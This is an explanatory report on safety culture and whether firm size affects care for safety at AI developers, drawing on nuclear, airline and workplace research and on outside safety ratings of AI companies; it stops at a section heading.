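# Safety culture and competition in large technology firms and smaller AI labs

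## What are safety culture, a large technology firm and a smaller AI lab?

Safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals. The term comes from nuclear power, and researchers have since applied it to hospitals, railways, oil refineries and space flight. It is now also used to discuss companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), where the conflict is often between testing a model for longer and releasing it sooner.

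Two kinds of company develop the most capable AI models. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba had large businesses in advertising, software or retail before they sold AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral exist mainly to develop it. To test whether the older, larger companies take less care, researchers need a definition of safety culture that outsiders can check and a way to classify companies that still works after they grow or are acquired, and both are hard to find.

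### The nuclear definition

A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. The term spread through the nuclear industry, but people interpreted it differently and nobody had explained how to assess it. The group tried to address both problems in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists usually call INSAG-4, after the group's initials.

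INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". "Overriding" means that safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict. "Warranted" is harder to apply, because somebody has to judge how serious an issue is. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), a sociologist's review of research on safety culture, cites Constance Perin's detailed study of four nuclear plants, in which she called this judgement the crux of the matter.

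In AI the judgement is harder still, because people disagree about which harms to count. Some researchers worry most about future systems that escape human control. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject that framing and look for danger in how present systems interact with people and institutions. One of their examples is a healthcare model that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Less is spent on Black patients in America than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were, even though its developers had been worried about bias. A company could be careful about one kind of harm and careless about the other. "Responsible AI work" covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety, so it is much broader than preventing catastrophe.

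The advisory group also expected almost any organisation to read a description of good safety culture and reply that it already does all this. It therefore looked for outward signs. Does the company pay bonuses on output alone, or also on safety performance? Does an internal safety unit report to senior management? Do staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available? What do managers tell employees who are unhappy that a safety problem has delayed the restart of a plant? Most of these questions apply to an AI company with little change if "restart of a plant" becomes "release of a model". The IAEA has also widened the definition. The 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers protection and safety in general and no longer mentions nuclear plants.

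### Levels and types of culture

The nuclear experts assumed that outward signs reveal underlying attitudes. Edgar Schein, whose work on organisational culture is a standard reference, was more cautious. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein (2010) divides culture into three levels by how visible they are. Artifacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as offices, dress, organisation charts, published lists of values and the way people behave in meetings. Espoused beliefs and values are what members say they do, or think they ought to do. Basic assumptions are the deepest level, and members take them so much for granted that they find any other way of acting inconceivable.

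Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein notes that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptians used them as tombs and the Maya used them as both tombs and temples. Espoused values can mislead more directly. Hewlett-Packard advertised teamwork and consensus as "The HP Way", but engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

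His account of where assumptions come from is especially relevant to young companies. A founder proposes a way of doing things, the group tries it, it appears to work, and after enough repetitions everyone forgets it was ever open to debate. *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, his earlier article in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines culture as the pattern of assumptions that a group has developed in coping with its problems and then teaches to new members as the correct way to think. An AI lab that has released several models without a serious accident could in this way come to assume that its testing is sufficient, whether or not it is.

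A second approach, from Westrum's *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004), sorts organisations by how they handle information, above all information that something is wrong. In a pathological organisation, leaders care most about personal power, and people hoard information or use it as a weapon. In a bureaucratic organisation, people care about rules and departmental territory, so a warning goes through the standard channels even when they are too slow. In a generative organisation, people care about the mission and get the warning to whoever needs it. Geraghty's *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies* reproduces a table in which pathological organisations shoot messengers, bureaucratic ones neglect them and generative ones train them.

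Westrum's example of a generative response is a hospital in Attleboro, Massachusetts, which learned in 1999 that its pathologists might be misreading prostate biopsies. It audited 279 biopsies and found 20 errors. It then hired consultants to check some 6,000 more, told the state authorities and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. Westrum admits that the typology has many supporting examples but few systematic tests, and that the link between culture and performance is a statistical tendency with many exceptions. The typology also has a limit when applied to AI. Good information flow helps an organisation reach its goals, whatever they are, so a lab whose mission is to be first could be thoroughly generative and still release too early.

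### What culture is often confused with

Most public argument about AI companies is about things that are easier to see than culture. The closest of these to culture is safety climate, which is how employees perceive the priority of safety at a given time. Researchers usually measure it by survey. If a lab asked its engineers in the week before a launch whether they felt able to delay it over a failed test, their answers would describe the climate. Those answers might change after a reorganisation or with a new manager. The culture would show in what the engineers and the people above them do when the test fails and the launch date hasn't changed. Schein treats climate as an artifact, a product of the culture's underlying assumptions. Silbey complains that many researchers set out to study culture but measure climate, because they use questionnaires about individual attitudes.

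Written documents belong to the level of espoused values. A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. INSAG-4 treats a policy statement as the primary sign of commitment at the top of an organisation, so such documents are some evidence of commitment. It also warns that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. Kroll and colleagues similarly describe "symbolic compliance", in which staff perform the rituals of risk management without reducing any risk.

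A company creates a safety team by assigning it staff and authority. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on the control of future AI systems, and dissolved it the following year. Both decisions are evidence of what the rest of the company believed, but neither is conclusive. A legal governance structure sets out who may overrule whom. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect members of the company's board. Such a power can protect safety only if the people who hold it learn of a problem in time and are willing to act, which depends on the habits of everyone below them.

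### Silbey's objection

Silbey thinks managers are mistaken to hope they can build a safety culture. In her account, much of the literature treats culture as a set of attitudes that cause safe behaviour, or as a property that the right organisational design will produce. Sociologists and anthropologists understand culture as both the product and the context of what people do, remade every time they act. On that view, a company cannot install a safety culture like a piece of equipment, and nobody can promise that it will prevent accidents.

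Her sharper complaint is that writers on safety culture seldom mention power or conflicting interests, and tend to look for fault among the workers with the least authority. Yet those workers often hold the critical information and cannot persuade their superiors to believe it. She observes that references to safety culture multiplied (about 570 in the 1990s, over 2,250 between 2000 and 2007) as governments, courts and unions were losing power over dangerous industries. She suggests that talk of culture suits a period in which responsibility moves from institutions to individuals. This part of her argument is weaker than the rest, because the counts show only that two trends coincided, and she claims no more than an affinity between them.

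Her best case is BP. An accident at its refinery in Texas City in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had relied heavily on rates of individual injury, such as from slips and falls, and took their improvement as a sign that its plants were safe. Meanwhile, it underfunded the management of its American plants and used routine overtime to meet production needs. An independent panel, whose report used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages, traced the failure to the systems and to the leadership above them. The case counts both for and against her argument, because BP's notion of safety hid the problem but a panel that relied heavily on the language of culture still found it.

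An AI company could make BP's mistake with benchmark scores. Kroll and colleagues treat a model's results on safety or fairness tests as properties of a component. Those results may be excellent even while the organisation around the model rushes its work and discourages bad news.

Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) share some of the doubt and argue that narrowing culture to "safety culture" risks losing the rigour that made the concept useful. By contrast, the IAEA offers organisations a model for setting goals and measuring progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*.

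The objection weakens a comparison between AI companies less than it first seems to. It applies to managers who want to manufacture a culture and consultants who reduce one to a survey score, but it still allows for observing that organisations differ. Silbey herself reports Diane Vaughan's comparison of NASA with the American air traffic control system, whose staff, unlike NASA's, openly discussed the most minor mishaps. Vaughan found that this difference in routine affected how well each organisation noticed trouble.

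Outsiders can therefore check only a company's conduct, such as whether it kept to its framework, how long it tested its models, whom it promoted, and what it did after a warning. Published ratings of the companies use some of this evidence. Access to a company's internal records and staff would let outsiders check more. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors to examine governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. They list safety culture among the slow-changing matters that should be assessed in depth periodically. They add that most outside assessments still rely on public information, and that companies that grant access can influence what gets published.

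### Sorting the companies

In this report, a large technology firm is a company that develops AI models and also has big established businesses in other areas. A stand-alone lab is a company of any size whose main business is developing AI models. The table below sorts the main developers by owner and source of funding.

| Developer | Owner | Main source of money | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Advertising, cloud computing | Unit of a large firm |
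| Meta's AI units | Meta | Advertising | Unit of a large firm |
| Microsoft's AI units | Microsoft | Software, cloud computing | Unit of a large firm |
| Amazon's AI units | Amazon | Retail, cloud computing | Unit of a large firm |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | Alibaba | Online retail, cloud computing | Unit of a large firm |
| xAI | SpaceX | Satellite internet, rocket launches | Former stand-alone lab, now in a large firm |
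| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and other investors | AI products, investors | Very large stand-alone lab |
| Anthropic | Investors, including Amazon and Google | AI products, investors | Very large stand-alone lab |
| Mistral | Founders and investors | AI products, investors | Small stand-alone lab |
| Cohere | Founders and investors | AI products, investors | Small stand-alone lab |
| Safe Superintelligence | Founders and investors | Investors | Small stand-alone lab |
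| Thinking Machines | Founders and investors | Mainly investors | Small stand-alone lab |

Not all of these companies are at the frontier, which Brundage and colleagues define as no more than a year behind the state of the art. A small lab that trains weaker models has fewer severe risks to manage, so a thin safety policy may matter less there than at OpenAI.

Several entries do not stay in one group. xAI was a stand-alone lab until it became part of SpaceX, and it changed groups on the day of the deal with the same models and largely the same people. Google DeepMind began as DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. OpenAI began as a small non-profit laboratory and now reports over a billion weekly users. Schein observes that people bring assumptions from their earlier groups into a new one, and that these assumptions change as the new group builds its own history. An acquired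 start-up may therefore keep its old habits for years or lose them quickly, and knowing who owns it is not enough to tell which.

The owners' column also shows Amazon, Google and Microsoft holding stakes in labs that compete with their own AI units. These stakes come from cloud partnerships, in which a cloud company gives an AI developer money or computing capacity in return for equity, spending commitments, access or other rights. A lab can be legally independent and still depend heavily on a large firm for computing capacity.

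"Size" may refer to a company's staff, capital, number of users or dependence on AI revenue, and a company may rank high on one measure and low on another. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars with few staff and before it had anything to sell. Meta reaches billions of people through its apps and makes its money from advertising, so a failed AI model would hurt it without threatening its survival. OpenAI has a user base comparable to a large technology firm's but no older businesses to support it. Anyone who claims that large companies take less care needs to specify the measure of size, because OpenAI is comparable to Google in number of users but to Mistral in dependence on AI revenue.

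## Why might a firm's size affect its care for safety?

A firm's size can make it more careful about safety in some ways and less careful in others. A large firm has more assets to lose in court and more money to pay for a delay, but it also has more layers of management between the engineer who finds a fault and the executive who can stop a release. A small lab may attract people who believe in its mission, but it may also run short of cash.

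Few of these arguments are specific to AI. Economists have tested some of them on airlines, nuclear plants and ordinary workplaces, which have had enough accidents and near misses to study. They have developed the argument about assets in the most detail.

### Assets that a court can take

A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent that harm, but the reason is weaker if the company could never pay the full sum. Lawyers call such a company "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Shavell (1986) analyzes how this affects the precautions it takes. He starts by observing that a liability larger than someone's assets deters them no more than a liability equal to those assets. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident as though it would cost $30,000.

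Suppose that an AI developer has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and that $40 million of extra testing would cut the chance to 0.5%. The testing prevents an expected $50 million of harm (0.5% of $10 billion), which is more than it costs. A firm with $200 billion at stake would have to pay for all the harm, so the testing saves it $50 million in expected liability and the firm buys it. A firm with $2 billion at stake can lose only that much, so the same testing saves it $10 million, which is less than the testing costs, and the firm does not buy it.

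| Firm's assets | Expected liability without the testing | Expected liability with it | Saving | Does the firm pay $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| $6 billion | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million | No |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| $200 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |

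A firm needs about $8 billion in assets for the testing to save it as much as it costs. Assets above $10 billion make no further difference, because the firm can already pay for all the harm. A stand-alone lab with $20 billion to lose would therefore have the same incentive as Alphabet. But the harm could be more than either could pay for. If it were $1 trillion, the testing would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the $200 billion firm only $1 billion. Every developer is judgment proof for the catastrophes that some AI researchers fear most, because none could pay for the full harm.

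Shavell's general model has the same structure. A firm spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though by less with each extra dollar. If an accident does harm H, the best x for society minimises x + p(x)H. A risk-neutral firm with assets y, less than H, will instead minimise x + p(x)y, so it spends too little on care. With very few assets it spends nothing, and its care rises as its assets grow.

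Low assets also distort a firm's decision about whether to do something dangerous. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the company could never lose more than its $100 million. A small lab could reason the same way about training a model that it would do better not to train.

The example depends on three assumptions: courts hold the developer fully liable, victims can prove that its model caused the harm, and the developer has no insurance.

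Even older industries do not always face full liability. In the United States, the economist Heyes points out, the Price-Anderson Act has largely removed nuclear operators' liability for damage outside their plants. If a law did the same for AI developers, the large firm would lose its extra reason to be careful. Courts may also apply a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care. This can give some firms more reason to test. If reasonable care includes the $40 million of testing, a firm that does the testing owes nothing after an accident. The firm with $6 billion would then spend $40 million to avoid $60 million of expected liability, although it refused when it had to pay for every accident regardless of care. The firm with $2 billion would still refuse, because it would avoid only $20 million.

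Cause may be harder to prove in AI than in an explosion or a plane crash, because a harmful act may involve a user, another company's product and several models. If victims could prove the cause only half the time, the testing would save the $200 billion firm $25 million, and that firm too would refuse to pay for it.

A firm with few assets has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover at a fair price would cost the $2 billion firm $100 million without the testing, and $80 million of that would pay for harm that the firm would otherwise never have to pay for. A government could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer could check whether firms did the testing, it would lower the premium by $50 million for those that did, so they would all spend the $40 million on testing. If the insurer couldn't check, a fully insured firm would have no financial reason to test. Shavell gives the example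 of a nuclear operator whose insurer cannot tell how well the operator trains its staff. An insurer of AI labs might face a similar difficulty, since it could confirm that a lab ran a test but could not easily judge how hard the testers tried to make the model fail.

A simpler remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such a rule may keep out firms that ought to be allowed in. For example, a $10 billion minimum would exclude a lab with $2 billion, even though the lab could easily afford the $50 million of expected harm that remains after careful testing.

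A large firm can also put itself in a small firm's position by placing a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets. Victims can then reach the parent's money only if a court is willing to hold the parent liable. Shavell considers it a useful remedy to extend liability to parents and other connected parties where they have assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. How courts would treat a $10 billion harm from an AI model is largely untested, so large firms' greater assets are a weaker reason to trust them than the arithmetic alone implies.

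### Reputation and lost income

Even without a lawsuit, a company that sells many products under one name may lose customers for all of them when one fails. If a Microsoft chatbot did serious harm, some buyers might also reconsider its cloud services, whereas Mistral has much less other business to lose. A company with more to lose may therefore have more reason to prevent accidents, but only if customers learn of the failure, blame the parent company and can switch to another supplier.

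The argument from reputation also requires people to recognise carelessness, and this is its weakest point. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, an economic study of airlines, Rose (1990) observes that passengers, employees and insurers all have strong reasons to monitor an airline's safety. But an airline that knows more than they do may still invest too little in it. Users of an AI model are probably worse placed than passengers to judge safety. They notice an offensive answer at once, but they cannot tell whether the developer shortened its tests of whether the model will help with biological weapons. A firm that wants to protect its name may therefore spend heavily on the faults that users can see. Sharing one name across many products also doesn't necessarily mean that a large firm has more at stake than a small one. A scandal might cost the large firm more in dollars, but it could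 close a lab with a single product.

Income is a more reliable motive for safety where an accident halts operations. American nuclear power is a test case. As electricity markets opened to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at reactors that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of industry-wide trends.

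Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. The reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction). Workers also received less radiation. Unsafe events are rare at nuclear plants, so the estimates are imprecise, but their direction stayed the same when she varied the method. She cites separate work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that the reactors' electricity generation also rose by 10 percentage points after the sales.

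Her explanation is that a reactor costs little to run once it is built, so each day of operation in a competitive market earned a large profit. A safety failure could shut the plant for a long time. Utilities that could pass their costs on to customers had less to lose from a shutdown.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, by Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai, challenges the size of the improvement. After correcting what they saw as problems in the data and method for initiating events, Lei and Tsai found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in a short comment. The two sides dispute whether safety improved, but neither reports that it got worse. The evidence is therefore firmer that profit-seeking owners need not neglect safety than that they improve it.

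Hausman notes two limits to her result that matter for AI. The mechanism depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and she doubts it would work under weaker rules. She also warns that the owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs, because there are no future profits to protect. The study examines changes in ownership and prices, so it tests the profit motive but provides no direct evidence about large and small firms.

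### Money to pay for a delay

A profitable company can delay a release to finish testing. If Alphabet holds back a model for three months, advertising still pays the salaries. A lab with six months of cash and one product may have to release its model before testing is finished, or at least show investors that it is about to. This argument depends on a shortage of money being what limits safety, and on the lab being unable to borrow or raise more easily.

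Firms have a stronger incentive to neglect safety when they are close to failure. If a risky release succeeds, the owners keep the gains. If it ends in disaster, they lose a company that was probably going to fail anyway, and limited liability protects the rest of their wealth. Skipping a test can therefore make sense for the owners even when it exposes everyone else to serious harm.

Rose tested the link between money and safety on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She asked whether an airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) in one year predicted its accidents in the next. Using the previous year's margin avoids confusing cause and effect, because an accident itself reduces profits. She also allowed for the length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, the harsh conditions in Alaska, and changes that affected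 all airlines in a given year.

Rose estimated that an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the 1980s, this meant about 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate just misses significance at the usual 5% level, but other evidence in the paper supports it. The link might have arisen because some managers are good at both profits and safety while others are bad at both, so Rose also compared each airline with its own record in other years. The link became stronger and the estimate more precise. She also cites a separate study of 105 airlines by Evans, which produced nearly the same estimate, though a less precise one.

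The link between profit and safety varied with an airline's size. Among the smaller airlines, an extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 2 to 3% fewer accidents. Among the largest, profits had no clear connection with accidents. Accidents were too rare to prove that these groups differed, so Rose examined incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Across 26 airlines over 1981–86, the difference between the groups was statistically clear. An extra point of margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with slightly more reported incidents.

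How sharply safety responded to margins varied with an airline's size. At a margin of zero, the accident rates of small and large airlines were statistically indistinguishable from those of medium-sized ones, so the result doesn't prove that small airlines were more dangerous. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have had easier access to finance, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, left them less freedom to cut back. Her "small" airlines were fairly large, because she lacked the data to include commuter carriers.

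For AI, the study supports a limited version of the argument. Cash can affect safety at a smaller firm, and a firm's care may vary from year to year with its finances. The study does not show that a rich firm will use its money to delay a release. It found no link between finances and safety at the largest airlines, but they could have spent heavily on safety every year or only as much as the regulator demanded. A small lab that has just raised several billion dollars may also be under less pressure to release a model than a division of a large firm that has to meet a quarterly target.

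### Distance from the people who decide

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, security experts and safety testers over many products, so it can employ specialists whom a small lab cannot afford. It has also usually dealt with regulators before. *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), a RAND study by John Mendeloff and three colleagues, makes this argument for ordinary workplaces. A small firm without its own experts pays more to identify dangers and learn how to reduce them. Its insurance premiums barely depend on its injury record, because it has too few injuries for an insurer to judge, and American safety inspectors fine it less. Mendeloff and his colleagues therefore expected small firms to be more dangerous.

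Compliance staff can also make safety seem like somebody else's job. In a large company, researchers, lawyers, product managers and a policy team may each approve a release, and each may assume that another group has examined the main danger. A tester's alarming result can be reduced to one line in a summary by the time it reaches an executive whose main concern is cloud sales. But several reviews also give a company more chances to catch a mistake, and it can avoid the confusion by making one person responsible for the decision. Only interviews with staff can show whether multiple reviews more often catch dangers or miss them inside AI firms.

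In a small lab, a tester may sit a few metres from the chief executive and can raise a problem the same afternoon. The lab may also have recruited people because they worry about the dangers of AI, and they might accept a delay that costs them money, or resign publicly if their employer breaks a promise. This improves safety only if the staff are willing to act on their beliefs and the founders are willing to listen. Founders can put pressure on staff just as quickly, and there may be no strong department to oppose a founder who has decided to release. Staff may even hurry because of the lab's mission. If they believe that the world is safer with their lab in the lead, they may see beating a less careful rival as a safety measure. Researchers have used formal models of technology races to study this problem.

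The RAND team separated the size of a firm from the size of each of its worksites. They calculated death rates using employment figures and 17,481 deaths that American safety inspectors investigated between 1992 and 2001. The rates leave out most deaths from road crashes and assaults, which the inspectors generally do not investigate.

In every major sector the study charted except retail, sites with fewer than 20 workers had death rates 4 to 10 times as high as the safest category of site. When the study compared sites of similar size, however, death rates no longer fell steadily as firms grew. Among sites with fewer than 20 workers, those run by firms with fewer than 20 workers had some of the lowest death rates. Rates were two to five times higher at similar sites run by firms with 20 to 999 employees, according to coverage of the study in the trade publication Insurance Journal (2006).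 When it announced the results, RAND (2006) suggested that small firms with a single site might deserve lighter regulation.

The researchers had not expected this. They suggest that the owner of a small firm often works on site and may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager would, but they had no earlier evidence for this explanation and call it speculative. They also suggest that coordinating many sites may be costly. Both ideas fit the argument that distance from decisions is dangerous, but small firms were not always safer. At small sites, the largest firms also did better than the middle group. At sites with more than 250 workers, the smallest firms running them generally had the highest death rates, so whatever protects small firms seems to disappear as a site grows. The work may also differ between sites, since a firm may do its riskiest work at small, remote ones.

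The study cannot rank AI companies, because its top category begins at 1,000 employees and would group the biggest stand-alone labs with Google and Amazon. It is more useful as a warning against treating the whole firm as the unit that matters. A small AI team inside a large company may resemble a remote worksite with nobody in charge, or it may have a leader who is there every day with the authority to stop a release.

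### Established businesses and huge audiences

A large firm can use its income to pay for safety work, but it may also hurry to protect that income. Suppose its search engine earns $200 billion a year, and delaying an AI product would let a rival permanently take 0.5% of that. The firm would lose $1 billion a year, in addition to any income lost from the AI product itself. A new lab that delayed would lose only sales of its own model.

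An established business gives a large firm reason to rush only if a rival's product threatens that business and lost customers would not return. Before a rival appears, the same business can slow the firm down. A search company that earns its money from ads has little reason to rush out a chatbot that answers questions without showing any. Such a firm may move slowly for years and then suddenly hurry, with no change in its size or its beliefs about safety.

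Large firms can also release a product to far more people at once. If a fault harms one user in a million, a release to 2 billion users harms about 2,000 people, while a trial with 100,000 users would probably harm nobody. A large firm therefore needs to take more care than a small one to harm as few people. This is a reason to demand more care from companies with large audiences, but it does not show that they are careless. They can offer a new model to a small share of users first and watch for problems. The argument also applies to OpenAI, which has a comparable audience.

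### Which findings could carry over to AI

Rose's finding on cash has the best chance of applying to AI, because financial pressure is not peculiar to airlines. Researchers would need a different measure, however, because many AI labs depend on investors. For these labs, operating margin is a weaker measure of pressure than how many months their cash will last and whether their investors would tolerate a delay. If the finding does apply, the greatest lapses should occur at smaller labs in years when money is hard to raise. It is of little use for comparing Google with OpenAI, since profits made no clear difference to accidents at the largest airlines.

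The nuclear finding is less likely to transfer to AI. A reactor that malfunctions stops earning money, but an AI model that gives dangerous advice can keep earning it. A regulator could create the missing incentive by suspending unsafe models, but AI regulators are new and don't yet have the record of inspections and closures that Hausman's explanation relies on. The airline finding may not transfer either. If FAA supervision kept safety steady at the largest carriers, large AI firms without such a supervisor might let their care for safety vary with their profits.

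The evidence on workplaces concerns harm to a firm's own employees, whom an owner sees every day. The people an AI model harms may be strangers in another country. If an owner's presence protects workers because the owner knows them, there is little reason to expect it to protect the public.

All of this will be hard to test because there are few accidents to study. Rose had 726 yearly airline records, averaging about 1.35 accidents each, and still could not establish from accidents alone that profits mattered more for safety at small carriers. There are only about a dozen leading AI developers, and most have been releasing powerful models for just a few years. Researchers could count near misses instead, as Rose did, but companies decide which ones to report. Rose warns that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents than careless ones, so an AI lab with a long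 list of published incidents might be the most careful in the industry.

Using counts of small failures to measure safety also assumes that small failures are correlated with large ones. Hausman openly makes this assumption because nobody can directly measure the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. It may be reasonable for reactors, where a malfunction could be an early step towards a serious accident, but it misled BP at Texas City.

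## Do safety ratings favour smaller labs?

Several groups of outside experts grade AI developers on how well they manage risk or how much they disclose, which offers a quick check on whether large firms take less care. In two detailed safety ratings, stand-alone labs come both first and last. Anthropic is first and OpenAI second in both, which probably contributes to the belief that specialist labs are more careful, but Mistral is last in one and Cohere in the other.

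### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broader of the two. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July and grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

Staff at the institute first collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They use company documents, benchmark results and news reports, and they send each company a survey of 35 questions to fill gaps. The indicators fall into six domains:

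| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The company's published policy on severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable systems |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing |
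| Information sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, stance on regulation |

Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, then read the evidence. Each reviewer gives letter grades in the domains closest to his or her field, and may weight some indicators more than others. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains. A domain with four indicators therefore counts as much as one with ten.

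| Company | Group | Score | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stand-alone lab | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Stand-alone lab | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Large firm | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | Large firm | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | Stand-alone lab | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Large firm | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | Now part of SpaceX | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | Stand-alone lab | 0.47 | No |
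| Mistral | Stand-alone lab | 0.33 | No |

No company scored above a C+ overall, or above a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and two of them singled out OpenAI for testing the widest range of risks. Google DeepMind came slightly behind, partly because its model cards gave less detail and partly because outsiders could not tell who at the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement. One reviewer said xAI's tests had "gaping holes". Mistral had published no framework, and its leaders tended to play down the risks of frontier models. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause commitments.

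A panel can notice things that a checklist would miss, but its grades also depend on which harms its members and the institute care about. Meta finished fourth overall but received a D- for current harms, below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both received a C-. A reader who worries mainly about current harms would rank these three differently. A company that doubts existential risk is bound to do badly in a domain about preparing for it. One indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures its policy views at least as much as how careful it is. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

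The choice of companies also limits any comparison by size. The institute looked mainly for developers of the most capable models, using a public leaderboard called Arena, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Amazon and Microsoft are missing, which leaves only three large firms, or four if xAI is counted as one.

### SaferAI's study of safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined only companies' frontier safety frameworks. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. At and after a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of developers promised to publish these frameworks, and the study covers the 12 that did.

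The researchers based 65 criteria on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), which produced 780 judgements. One criterion is whether a senior executive is responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a role in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Most companies scored 0%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four dimensions, which count equally towards the overall score.

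| Company | Group | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Other | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Other | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | Other | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Large firm | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Large firm | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Large firm | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
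| Amazon | Large firm | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | Other | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | Large firm | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | Other | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | Large firm | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Other | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

These marks are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that nuclear operators and airlines developed over decades. The standard does not explain all of the shortfall, though, because a company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the other frameworks would score 54%.

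G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, came third partly because SaferAI helped to write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help in a footnote and may have scored the framework fairly, but a company that drafts a policy with help from its future examiners is likely to cover what they look for. G42's best dimension was governance, where only Anthropic scored higher.

Disagreement about what a framework is for explains some of the gap at the bottom of the table. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise the risks of particular uses rather than catastrophes. Cohere explicitly declines to plan for models that copy themselves or act beyond human control because it considers the research on those dangers immature, and this choice is part of the reason it scored 8%.

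Anthropic's score is out of date because Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

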